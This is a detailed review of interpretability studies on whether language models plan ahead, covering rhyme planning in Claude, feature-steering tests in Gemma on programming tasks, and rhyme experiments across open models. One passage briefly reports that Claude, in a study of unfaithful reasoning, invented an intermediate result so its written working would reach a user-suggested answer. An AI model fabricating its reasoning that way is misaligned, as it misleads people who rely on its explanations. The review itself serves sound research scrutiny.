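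The features at the line break appear to be the ordinary ones for these words, also active when the model reads them, rather than special planning features. The model's use of the line break may not be specific to rhyming either. Lindsey and colleagues often saw Claude store important information on line breaks and punctuation, such as features for a harmful request on the line breaks after a user's message.

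### Suppressing one word and injecting another

The team then tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. They suppressed features at the line break by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal peak activity, usually minus ten, and injected others at 5 to 15 times their peak.

In one set of tests, the second line was already there up to "starving" and Claude had to finish it. In another, Claude wrote the whole line, and the researchers estimated the share of each last word from 500 samples per condition. Lindsey and colleagues report these as the likeliest endings:

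| Change at the line break | Ending, rest of the line fixed | Last word, whole line rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| "Rabbit" suppressed | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| "Rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, "green" injected | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Rhyme with "it" suppressed, rhyme with "ee" injected | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

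The second row is strong evidence of forward planning. "A starving habit" is an odd phrase, yet Claude gave it a probability of 95% after the team suppressed "rabbit", so the state at the line break influenced the choice of word more than the fit with the words already written.

But setting a feature to minus ten times its peak both removes the plan and pushes the model away from the word, so the 2% doesn't measure how often Claude would write "rabbit" if it hadn't planned to. The published examples of rewritten lines are mostly readable verse, which is some evidence that the steering didn't just make the model incoherent.

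Over 500 samples, suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" less common too. The share of lines ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, a drop too large to put down to chance, while lines ending in "it" became more common. This also complicates the paper's summary, where Lindsey and colleagues say that inhibiting "rabbit" can cause Claude to rewrite the line so that it ends in "habit", as happened in one of their examples.

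Without steering, a third of the lines ended in "it", and the paper's diagrams show no planned-word feature for that ending. So in the study's main example couplet, the two plans it identified account for a little over half of the lines Claude writes. The other lines may follow plans that the transcoder did not capture, or Claude may have improvised them.

The paper also argues that Claude does more than predict its own output, because it represents several candidate last words at once. That alone isn't convincing, because a model that often writes either "rabbit" or "habit" would represent both even if it were only forecasting its last word. The interventions are much better evidence, because editing a passive forecast wouldn't change the ending.

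### Changes in the middle of the line

To test for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break appear again in this graph, where they feed features for comparisons that end in a noun. These comparison features are active before phrases such as "like a".

The team then gave Claude the line as far as "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit". Claude continued with "a powerful habit" instead of the simile "like a starving rabbit".

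This example is more persuasive because the change was grammatical. If injecting "green" produces a line about a garden, Claude may just be writing about green things, with no particular ending in view. The words "like a" have no such connection with rabbits, but they help a sentence lead up to the word "rabbit".

The table provides some further support. When Claude could write its own line, the line ended with "green" 73% of the time. When it had to continue from "a starving", the three most likely endings, all containing "green", totaled only 41%, even though the injection was three times as strong. The simplest explanation is that Claude chose words that led to "green" when it was free to. The comparison is rough because the injection strengths differ and the table lists only the most likely endings.

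The third standard of proof requires intermediate words that lead to the planned one. This study meets it for the carrot couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't measure how often intermediate words lead to a planned word in other poems.

### Only the line break worked

The researchers also tested whether the position of the intervention matters. At each token of the couplet in turn, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and recorded the probability that the line would end in "green". The intervention affected this probability only at the line break.

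*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) splits this result into three claims: steering works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, since the position could be right before the last word, where steering could push that word into the output directly. The other two claims make the result evidence of planning.

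Injecting "green" just before the last word had no effect, possibly because the feature simply represents the word. At the line break, Claude treats it as a candidate ending. Just before the end of the line, it might only indicate that the text already says "green", which is no reason to write it again.

If so, the sweep shows where this feature works as a plan, but it doesn't rule out the plan existing elsewhere. Claude could copy the plan to later tokens in another form, and steering on these features wouldn't detect that copy.

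Jacopin also writes that the original study gives no steering strength. That is true of the location sweep, but the diagrams for the other experiments on the couplet include the multipliers.

### How many poems the result rests on

The study uses more than one prompt, but its detailed account of the mechanism rests almost entirely on the carrot couplet. The published graphs, the suppression tests, the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" and the location sweep all use it.

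In a broader injection test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" as planned words in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 lines if they tried each word once in each poem.

The injected words usually broke the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote a line about a lone white rabbit. The state at the line break could therefore override the rhyme as well as determine which rhyming word Claude used. One of the eight lines that the paper presents as successes ends in "hare", which fits a feature for the animal better than one for the exact word.

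However, the 70% result shows that Claude will usually write towards a word if someone puts it at the line break, not how often Claude puts one there itself. The evidence on that is a footnote, where the team reports finding planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. They don't say how many poems that was. They offer two explanations for the rest: the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or Claude may not always plan.

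If the transcoder is at fault, Claude might plan nearly every rhyme. If Claude is improvising in the other poems, planning is only one of its ways of finding a rhyme. The study doesn't provide a way to tell which explanation is right.

### How well the 2025 objection fits

Nainani and colleagues' criticisms of fixed horizons and task-specific probes don't apply to this study, as they partly concede in their appendix. The graph starts from the output and can lead back to any earlier token, so the planning distance was a finding, not set in advance. They also based their definition of planning on the study.

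Their complaint about single prompts fits the account of the mechanism but not the injection test. Their complaint about narrow domains fits well, because all the evidence for planned words comes from rhyming verse. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether models use the same mechanisms for metrical poetry, paragraphs and code. They also doubt that more complex plans could correspond to a fixed set of features, as the plan to write "rabbit" does.

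The paper gives one other example of working backwards, from a study of unfaithful reasoning. When a person suggested the answer to a problem, Claude made up an intermediate result so that its written working would reach that answer. This extends the evidence for backward planning beyond verse, but the goal came from the prompt, so the example doesn't show whether Claude sets itself a goal in advance.

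Other researchers also object that outsiders can't check the result. Maar and colleagues point out that Claude is proprietary and that training the cross-layer transcoder used in the method takes days on a high-end graphics processor, even for a model of modest size. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, calls the finding "a single-lab observation" until others reproduce it on independent models. Attempts to reproduce it on open models have had mixed results.

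This objection limits what we can conclude from the experiments, though it doesn't make them wrong. The obvious next steps would be to run the location sweep on a second poem and to count the planned-word features in a new sample of a hundred, but nobody outside Anthropic can do either.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

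Some checks on the method are also weaker than they look. When the team changes one feature and another responds, the response can be partly an artifact of the procedure, which holds earlier layers at their edited values. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output, which is the kind of evidence shown in the table above.

The most relevant gap for planning is that a graph takes Claude's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. In the couplet, later tokens have to attend to the line break, where the "rabbit" features are. The graph can show that information flowed from the line break to those tokens, but not why they attended to it.

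Jacopin quotes the paper as saying that this sort of interaction is "invisible to our current approach", and presents work on attention heads in a small open model as filling that gap. The quoted sentence is about a different task, in which Claude gives the opposite of a French word, but the limitation is general and also applies to the poems.

### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers returned to planned rhymes in July 2026 with a newer model and a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Before passing a hidden state to the decoder, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by a matrix J, which the researchers calculate separately for each layer:

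J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state h at position t would affect the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average it over positions and over a thousand varied texts. The lens then gives a score to each token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and U is the decoder's table of weights. A high score means that hidden states like this one tend to make the model output that token, either now or later. The lens doesn't require choosing a distance or training a probe for rhymes. But it doesn't show when a word will appear, and a version based only on effects at the current position gave similar results overall.

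The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the next line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers next swapped "fight" and "light" in the hidden states by measuring how much of each word's vector a hidden state contained, exchanging the two amounts and leaving the rest unchanged. Claude then wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

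Editing the planned rhyme changed the word before it, as it had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This edit was also gentler. It swapped amounts already in the hidden state, whereas the 2025 study had pushed features to ten times their normal peak in the opposite direction. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on extreme steering.

The new evidence is weaker in other ways. The demonstration uses one couplet. The researchers also made the swap at every token position, so the result can't show that the line break is the planning site or that an early plan carried through to the end. Having "light" in the hidden state right before "morning" might have been enough to produce the same result.

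The paper does report success rates for swaps of this kind, but on 50 factual questions with a hidden intermediate step, not on rhymes. The swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one question, the model has to think of a spider to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changes its answer from 8 to 6. This is good evidence of hidden reasoning steps, but the model uses all of these steps to produce the next word, so the results don't show that it plans later text.

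Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says swapping the planned rhyme changes "the whole line". In the paper's example, only the last two words changed.

The summary also describes an experiment in which the researchers removed, at every position, the strongest contents that the lens could identify. Claude still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller, intact model. This is expected if planned rhymes are among those contents. But a model that improvises also has to represent a rhyming word just before writing it, and the deletion would have removed that too. To distinguish planning from improvisation, the researchers would have to delete the contents only at the line break.

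## A causal test for planning at any distance, applied to code

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test for planning that researchers outside Anthropic could apply to any model and any text, at any distance. They wrote down what makes the carrot couplet an example of planning and turned those criteria into a partly automated procedure.

They ran the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, mostly with short programming problems. They chose this model mainly because Google DeepMind (2024) had released sparse autoencoders for all of its layers, called Gemma Scope. They used the ones trained on MLP outputs, with 16,384 features per layer.

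### The two criteria

Suppose a model is about to write token y_n and will later write token y_m. The test checks whether a feature f, in layer l at an earlier position t, is part of a plan for y_m. W_l[f] is the feature's direction.

The first criterion, Future-Token Encoding, is that this direction points towards the later token. The researchers multiply the direction by U, the decoder's table of weights, and require y_m to be among the K highest scores:

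y_m ∈ top-K(U · W_l[f])

This is the logit lens applied to a feature instead of a whole hidden state. The scores depend only on the feature, so they are the same in every text.

The second criterion, Precursor Influence, is causal. The researchers subtract a multiple of the direction from the hidden state h at that layer and position, and let the model continue:

h_{l,t} → h_{l,t} − α · W_l[f]

For some strength α above zero, three things have to happen:

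1. The next token, y_n, changes.
2. At least one of the tokens in between, y_{n+1} to y_{m−1}, changes.
3. The later token, y_m, disappears from the output.

To count as planning, a feature must meet the criteria for both forward planning, which the third condition tests, and backward planning, which the other two conditions test.

The test can therefore exclude clear cases of forward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", subtracting an early representation of the city could remove "Austin" but would leave "is" unchanged, so the feature would fail the second criterion.

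Nainani and colleagues say their criteria work at any distance of one token or more, but at a distance of one there is no token in between that could change. The test can therefore only detect plans for a token at least two positions ahead. This means it can't classify the choice of "an" before "accountant", one of the cases Hanna and Ameisen study, as planning.

### Labels and pipeline

The researchers sort features into four groups:

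- **Planning:** the feature meets both criteria for a later token that isn't in the prompt.
- **Improvisation:** the feature promotes a later token but affects it only right before the model writes it.
- **Neither:** the feature doesn't promote any later token. It may still matter for grammar or formatting.
- **Can't say:** the later token already appears in the text, or the steering produces nonsense.

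Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so the pipeline narrows the search:

1. Find a circuit, the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction of y_n when all the others are set to zero.
2. Keep the features in the circuit that promote a token the model goes on to write, and group those that promote the same one.
3. Subtract each group's combined direction at a range of strengths, and check the three conditions.
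4. For groups that pass, work backwards to find the earliest feature that is enough to remove the later token.
5. Test the remaining features right before the later token, to identify improvisation.

To build the circuit, the team has to estimate how much the probability p of the correct token would change if a feature with activation a were switched off. It averages the slope of p at ten points as the activation falls to zero:

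effect ≈ −(a/10) · Σ_{k=1}^{10} ∂p/∂a, with the slope taken at a(1 − k/10)

The paper understates the size of the search by a factor of ten. It gives 4.2 million tests per prompt for 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens, but the product is about 42 million. A circuit contains 20,000 to 30,000 features (counting a feature again at each position), so limiting the search to the circuit shrinks it by a factor of roughly 1,400 to 2,100, not 150. Testing features in groups of about 50 brings the total reduction to a factor of at least 70,000, not the stated 10,000. The error doesn't affect the results.

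Even the corrected reduction overstates how selective the circuit is, because most features are inactive at any given token and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. According to the paper's appendix, only 32 features per layer are active at each position. That would leave about 83,000 candidates in a 100-token prompt, of which the circuit keeps a quarter to a third. The actual number of candidates may differ, because Google DeepMind describes the Gemma Scope autoencoders as a type in which the number of active features can vary.

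It's more important to know how many plans the pipeline misses. Nainani and colleagues say that it preserves almost all genuine planning positions, but they don't report comparing it with an exhaustive search on even one short prompt. The autoencoders cover only the MLP outputs, so the pipeline could miss a plan that attention carries. It could also miss a plan in the part of the prediction that the circuit doesn't recover.

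### Sorting a list by its second value

The programming problems come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of 974 short Python tasks, each with tests that a correct program has to pass. One asks for a function that sorts a list of school subjects and marks by mark. The instruction-tuned Gemma model solves it with this line:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value in each pair, the mark. Without the part after the comma, Python would sort the pairs alphabetically by subject and the function would fail the tests.

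The test concerns Gemma's choice after writing `sorted(marks`, when it can either close the bracket or add a comma and specify how to sort. Gemma writes the comma at position 297 and the "1" at position 305. The pipeline found a first-layer feature, active at "sorted" (position 294), whose highest-scoring token is "1". That token appears nowhere in the prompt, so the feature isn't just copying it.

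The researchers then subtracted 80 times the feature's direction. Gemma wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the function ended there. The subtraction had changed the next token, removed the tokens in between, and prevented "1" from appearing, so the feature met all three conditions. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1". The planned token is eight tokens after the comma and eleven after "sorted", and the researchers didn't have to choose either distance in advance.

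The comma is a good place to look for planning, because it only makes sense if something follows it. But the three conditions are hardly independent here. If Gemma writes a closing bracket instead of the comma, the rest of the line disappears too, so any intervention that causes this swap will pass all three. The same intervention also removed `key` and `lambda`, and only the first condition connects the effect to "1" in particular.

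Even then, the model may not have singled out the "1". Hanna and Ameisen consider a similar objection to their own work, that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single word made of several tokens. They reply that models also plan the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. The objection is stronger for `key=lambda x: x[1]`, a stock phrase in Python. Gemma may have represented the whole phrase as a unit, or only the idea of sorting by the second value.

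A simple check, which the paper doesn't report, would be to ask for a function that sorts by the first value and see whether the feature is still active at "sorted". If it is, it probably reflects what usually follows "sorted" in Python code. This is a real possibility for a first-layer feature, because the model has had only one round of attention to connect the word with the instructions.

### A feature for "2" before the task is known

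Another example asks for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base and n layers. The tuned model writes the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "2" while the model was predicting the opening bracket, it wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead. That function returns n, so it gives 5 instead of 35 in the first test.

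According to the paper, Gemma was planning for the "2" as early as position 18, more than 160 tokens before the formula. Position 18 is the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", so Gemma has not yet processed the words that specify which number to find.

The hidden state at "find" therefore can't contain anything about tetrahedral numbers. The appendix also gives the prompt for a task about tuples divisible by a given number, which is identical to this one up to and including "find". The feature for "2" must be just as active at "find" in that prompt, so it can't be a plan for the "2" in (n + 2).

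Subtracting it still changed the program, probably because later tokens attend to "find" and strong steering there affects how the model processes the instruction. The pipeline reports only the earliest position where steering works, so Gemma may well have stored a real plan for the formula closer to the bracket. But the example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without storing a plan. This is the method's most serious problem, and it affects one of the three cases that the paper presents as clear planning.

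The remaining case is more convincing. The task is to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, and the tuned Gemma model begins with `digits.sort()`. A feature that promotes "sort" is active in layer 17 at the token right before "digits", after the model has read the whole task. With that feature suppressed, the model writes a tidy program that finds the largest single digit instead. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the program returns 3 rather than 321.

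The steered program is wrong but coherent, so the intervention didn't simply break the model. However, only a full stop separates "digits" from "sort", so the example shows planning over a very short distance. The model could also be choosing between two familiar ways to begin, sorting the list or looking for a maximum.

### Results on 60 tasks

Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 tasks that the tuned model solves and then gave the base model the tasks on which the tuned model had planned or improvised:

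| Label for the tuned model | Tasks | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Without either label | 36 | 36 | Not reported |

The abstract's main conclusion, that planning isn't universal, is based partly on the 13 tasks labeled as planning and the 11 given the other label. But the pipeline gave neither label to the remaining 60% of tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were ambiguous and how many had no feature promoting a later token. Planning could therefore be much more common than 13 in 60, or rarer if some of the 13 resemble the "2" at "find".

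Code is a difficult domain for this test because programs constantly reuse names and symbols. In the task about divisible tuples, features promoted "for" before the model wrote it, and subtracting them met both criteria. The case still counts as "can't say" because "for" had already appeared. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes any plan for a token already in the text, such as a variable name.

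The paper also reports that Gemma switches between planning and improvisation from one token to the next, so a single program can contain both. It doesn't explain how the whole task then gets one label. If one planning feature is enough, longer programs will get the planning label more often simply because the pipeline has more chances to find one.

The pipeline can measure how far ahead a planned token lies, but Nainani and colleagues give positions only for their worked examples. The average distance over the 13 planning tasks would have been useful.

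### The base model and the tuned model

The base model solved 7 of the 13 planning tasks and all 11 improvisation tasks. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if both groups were equally hard for the base model, all six failures would fall among the planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time.

The comparison between the two models is less informative. The researchers selected tasks that the tuned model solves, so its 100% is guaranteed, and the base model could only do as well or worse. This excluded tasks that only the base model solves, which would have shown whether tuning also makes some plans worse.

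Difficulty could also explain the gap between the two groups. Tasks with longer programs or less familiar formulas may be more likely to get the planning label, and a weaker model would fail them more often whether or not it plans. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to compare planning and improvisation tasks of similar length and difficulty.

The researchers looked inside the base model on the planning tasks and found that it too plans in many cases, though they don't say how many. From this they conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. They also describe two ways the base model's plans fail.

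The base model had competing plans on the tetrahedral task. Like the tuned model, it had features for "2", but it also had features for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula.

This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because random damage would rarely turn a wrong formula into a right one. Describing it as two competing plans is less convincing. The wrong formula also contains a "2", so the feature for "2" doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The model probably chose between two formulas, and the minus sign is just a token that appears in only one of them.

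The other failure is choosing the wrong target. On the task about the largest number, the base model planned towards "max" and never sorted the digits. Suppressing the "sort" feature in the tuned model made it fail in the same way, so the choice to sort seems to matter. But if the base model's program starts with `max_num`, as the steered model's does, then "max" is its next token. By definition, planning involves tokens further ahead than the next one, so in that case the "max" features would not be evidence of planning.

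The two examples make it plausible that tuning helps a model choose between solutions it already represents. They don't show that this explains all six failures, or that tuning never creates a new plan. The team also analyzed both the base and tuned models with autoencoders trained on the base model, which could miss features that appeared only during tuning.

### One couplet

The tuned Gemma model finished the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on each prediction before the rhyme and found no feature that met both criteria.

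They then manually inspected the circuit for "habit", which contains about 26,000 features. One group of features responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to phrases about compulsion, such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final token. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma combines the sound and the theme at that point to find a word that fits both.

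That is a reasonable account of this line, but the paper announces several poem prompts and reports only one. Its negative result therefore has the weakness that Nainani and colleagues criticise in earlier studies. Claude also showed no planned-word features in about half of the poems, so one poem without a detectable plan would be unsurprising even in a model that often plans.

The definition also makes planning hard to detect in this line. Nothing in "A tasty treat, a crunchy" clearly depends on "habit". If Gemma had chosen the word early, removing it might have changed only the ending, which the test would not have counted as planning.

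So the contrast with Claude is weaker than the abstract suggests with its claim that Gemma "solves the same poem generation task through improvisation". That conclusion may still be right, because Jacopin later found that steering or patching the line break did not affect the rhyme in the base version of the same model. However, Maar and colleagues report that steering can shift rhymes in many models.

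### How easily a feature can pass

The false plan at "find" could be an isolated case or a sign that the criteria are too easy to meet. How easy they are to meet depends partly on K, the number of top-scoring tokens that count for the first criterion. The paper gives no general value for K, but its examples use the top ten.

Jacopin puts Gemma's vocabulary at 256,768 tokens. If features promoted tokens at random, then in a circuit of 25,000 features, any given later token would appear in the top ten of about one. The average group has about 50 features, so random promotion probably doesn't explain most matches. But common tokens such as digits may appear much more often than average, and a larger K would produce more chance matches.

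Features with several meanings make this worse. Nainani and colleagues found some that met both criteria although only one of each feature's top ten tokens appeared later and the others had nothing to do with the task. Removing such a feature also removes its other meanings, any of which could have caused the change in the output. Nainani and colleagues suggest requiring that a feature have a clear interpretation, which would help.

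The second criterion should exclude these cases, but it isn't very specific. When a model's next token changes, the tokens after it usually change too, so the first condition nearly guarantees the second. A later token can disappear for many reasons, especially in a short program. The second condition can also reject a real plan if the planned token appears elsewhere in the new output for an unrelated reason, as a "1" easily could.

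The criterion also needs to hold at only one strength α, so the researchers can try several and accept any that works. The published planning examples use 60 or 80. At 80, suppressing "1" ended the sorting function cleanly, but suppressing a minus sign in another program produced rows of quotation marks. As in the Claude experiments, steering this strongly can also push the model away from a word instead of just switching the feature off.

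Excluding nonsensical outputs could also remove some of the strongest plans, because a model that depends heavily on a plan might be more likely to produce nonsense without it.

The paper reports no control with random features, which would address much of this uncertainty. The researchers could subtract the directions of randomly chosen features at the same layer, position and strength, and count how often the later token disappears. If random features passed the second criterion half the time, the 13 planning labels would be weak evidence of planning.

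Jacopin's rhyme experiments did include a control with random features, run on three combinations of model and transcoder. Random features never raised the target word's probability above 0.00007, while the real feature raised it to 0.48 in Gemma-2-2B. But random features also had their strongest effect at the final token of the prompt, so he could learn little about rhyming from where the effect occurred. A control matters even more for the programming tasks, because making a model write a particular word is much harder than making it avoid one.

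A more basic limitation is that the definition ties every plan to a single token. A programmer who plans to sort a list could write `digits.sort()` or `sorted(digits)`, and one who plans to use a formula can write its factors in any order. The definition Hanna and Ameisen use also covers concepts, so it fits such cases better. In the tetrahedral example, Gemma chose between a formula and a recursive function, and "2" was just the part of the formula that the method could detect.

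Nainani and colleagues submitted the paper on 25 August 2025, and its preprint record lists no revision. They published their code, so other researchers could run the missing control. Jacopin, who tested planning in the same model a year later, doesn't cite the paper or use its programming tasks.

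## Rhyme experiments across open models

Earlier work found evidence that Claude, a proprietary model, plans its rhymes and that Gemma-2-2B improvises them, but the Gemma evidence came from a single couplet. In January 2026, Maar and colleagues published a much broader test, which looked for planned rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. They tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of every size but one. They trained no transcoders, and the computing cost only $600 to $800, according to their project page on Manifund, a fundraising site for researchers.

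### Steering towards another rhyme

The team chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king" and those that rhyme with "night". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They steered the hidden state h at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, by adding this vector:

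v = 1.5 · (average h over lines with the new rhyme − average h over lines with the old rhyme)

Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one line, and subtracting removes what both groups share, such as being the first line of a couplet. What remains should mostly be the difference in rhyme. For the strongest models, a few example lines were enough to produce a working vector.

The researchers tried every layer and both positions, then reported the combination that worked best. They don't mention using a separate set of lines to choose it, so the reported effects may be slightly too large. Each model wrote a second line 50 times for every test line, or 1,000 times per rhyme family.

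Larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and tuned versions more reliably than base versions. When steered at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even when they weren't steered.

In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B normally continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations diverge several words before the rhyme, as expected from backward planning, but a few good examples can't show that this happens regularly.

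### The regeneration test

To measure this, Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer shows that the line belongs to a rhyme. If the model still chooses "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. Chance is the average rate at which the model ends such lines with a word from one of the other rhyme families.

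All 23 models beat chance. Lines written under steering returned the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines returned their original one.

The steered lines are the better evidence because the topic could explain part of the result for ordinary lines. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness. The second line will probably stay on that subject, and might end in "light" even if the rhyme had no influence until the last word. Under steering, the first line keeps its old ending and topic, so the topic no longer makes the new rhyme more likely. The steering vector may still encode some of what lines ending in "night" or "bright" are usually about, although the team tried to balance the words in its training lines.

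Because the test removes only the last word, a model could pass even if the rhyme influenced only the word just before it. To see how early in the line the influence begins, the researchers compared the model's predictions with and without steering at each token of the same second line. In one example, steering changed the most likely word after "Now" from "it" to "all", although the predictions as a whole were still similar at that point. The first differences appeared at roughly the same relative position in small and large models. Among models that already rhymed reliably, earlier differences didn't go with better rhymes, and sometimes a model wrote the rhyming word before the line had reached a natural end.

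### Answers that need "a" or "an"

Maar and colleagues also tested whether a planned answer affects the article ("a" or "an") before it. They paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", wrote questions that suggest one or the other, and calculated steering vectors from 13 questions per noun. They then applied these vectors at the end of a new question.

Steering shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models, but the nouns were harder to shift. When a question strongly suggested one animal, steering produced the other at only a fraction of its normal rate. It worked quite well on neutral questions, such as which large mammal is endangered.

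This extends the evidence beyond verse, though only over a very short distance, since the noun comes right after the article. The vectors could also contain the article itself, because every training question for "elephant" calls for "an" and every one for "whale" calls for "a". If so, the article would change even if the model never used the planned noun to choose it.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B suggests that this concern is real. The model had to answer questions with "there is 1" or "there are 3". When the researchers steered it towards 3 on questions with the answer 1, the verb changed to "are" in 52.8% of cases but the number never changed, so the steering vector apparently acted on the verb directly.

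In the other direction, the verb changed in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. For one question about lost keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time, whereas adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1". Maar and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the vector also carried the planned number. But with only ten test questions for each answer, this question could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

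### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

The team traced how the rhyme reaches the middle of the second line in the tuned version of Gemma2 9B. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read from the steering direction. They then ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run.

In the couplet about the brick house, they measured the effect after "enduring", where the unsteered model prefers "every" (leading to "every trick") and the steered model prefers "sun" (leading to "sun and rain"). They subtracted the model's raw score for "every" from its score for "sun":

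- Without steering, the difference was −2.6, which makes "every" about 13 times as likely as "sun".
- With steering, it was 5.48, which makes "sun" about 240 times as likely as "every".
- With only the two heads changed, it was 4.61, which makes "sun" about 100 times as likely.

The share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is therefore:

(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 7.21 / 8.08 ≈ 89%

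In the other three couplets, the heads recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. A high share doesn't always change the model's choice. In the couplet with 66%, the difference rose from −4.94 to −1.07, so the model still preferred its original word. The researchers picked places where steering had a large effect, so the four couplets don't show how much these heads matter in an average line.

The heads attend from every token of the second line to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute significantly at only a few points, usually towards the end. They contributed little in the question-answering task, where a head in layer 39 seemed more important.

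### The line break in larger models

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Steering at the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues had found Claude's planned words, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In May 2026, *Where's the Plan?* examined this difference with probes and activation patching in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word a model would write, and tested them on another 200. In the largest Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

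The researchers then used patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The two words have similar meanings but different rhymes, so a change in topic can't easily explain a change in rhyme. The prompts also included the first few words of the second line, which the models had to finish.

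The table gives the share of completions, in per cent, that took the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of information at the line break to produce the rhyme. Information about the rhyme was also readable there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B, but those models hardly used it, a pattern also seen in Hanna and Ameisen's animal stories.

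When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the last word had a strong effect in early layers, but that effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect of the line break rose at the same point and peaked in layer 33, where 63% of completions took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%). They call this a handoff from the last word to the line break.

The interval is wide because it rests on five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. It is probably still too narrow, since resampling only five pairs poorly estimates how much couplets vary in general. But a steering experiment with far more lines showed the same pattern. Steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, but had no clear effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

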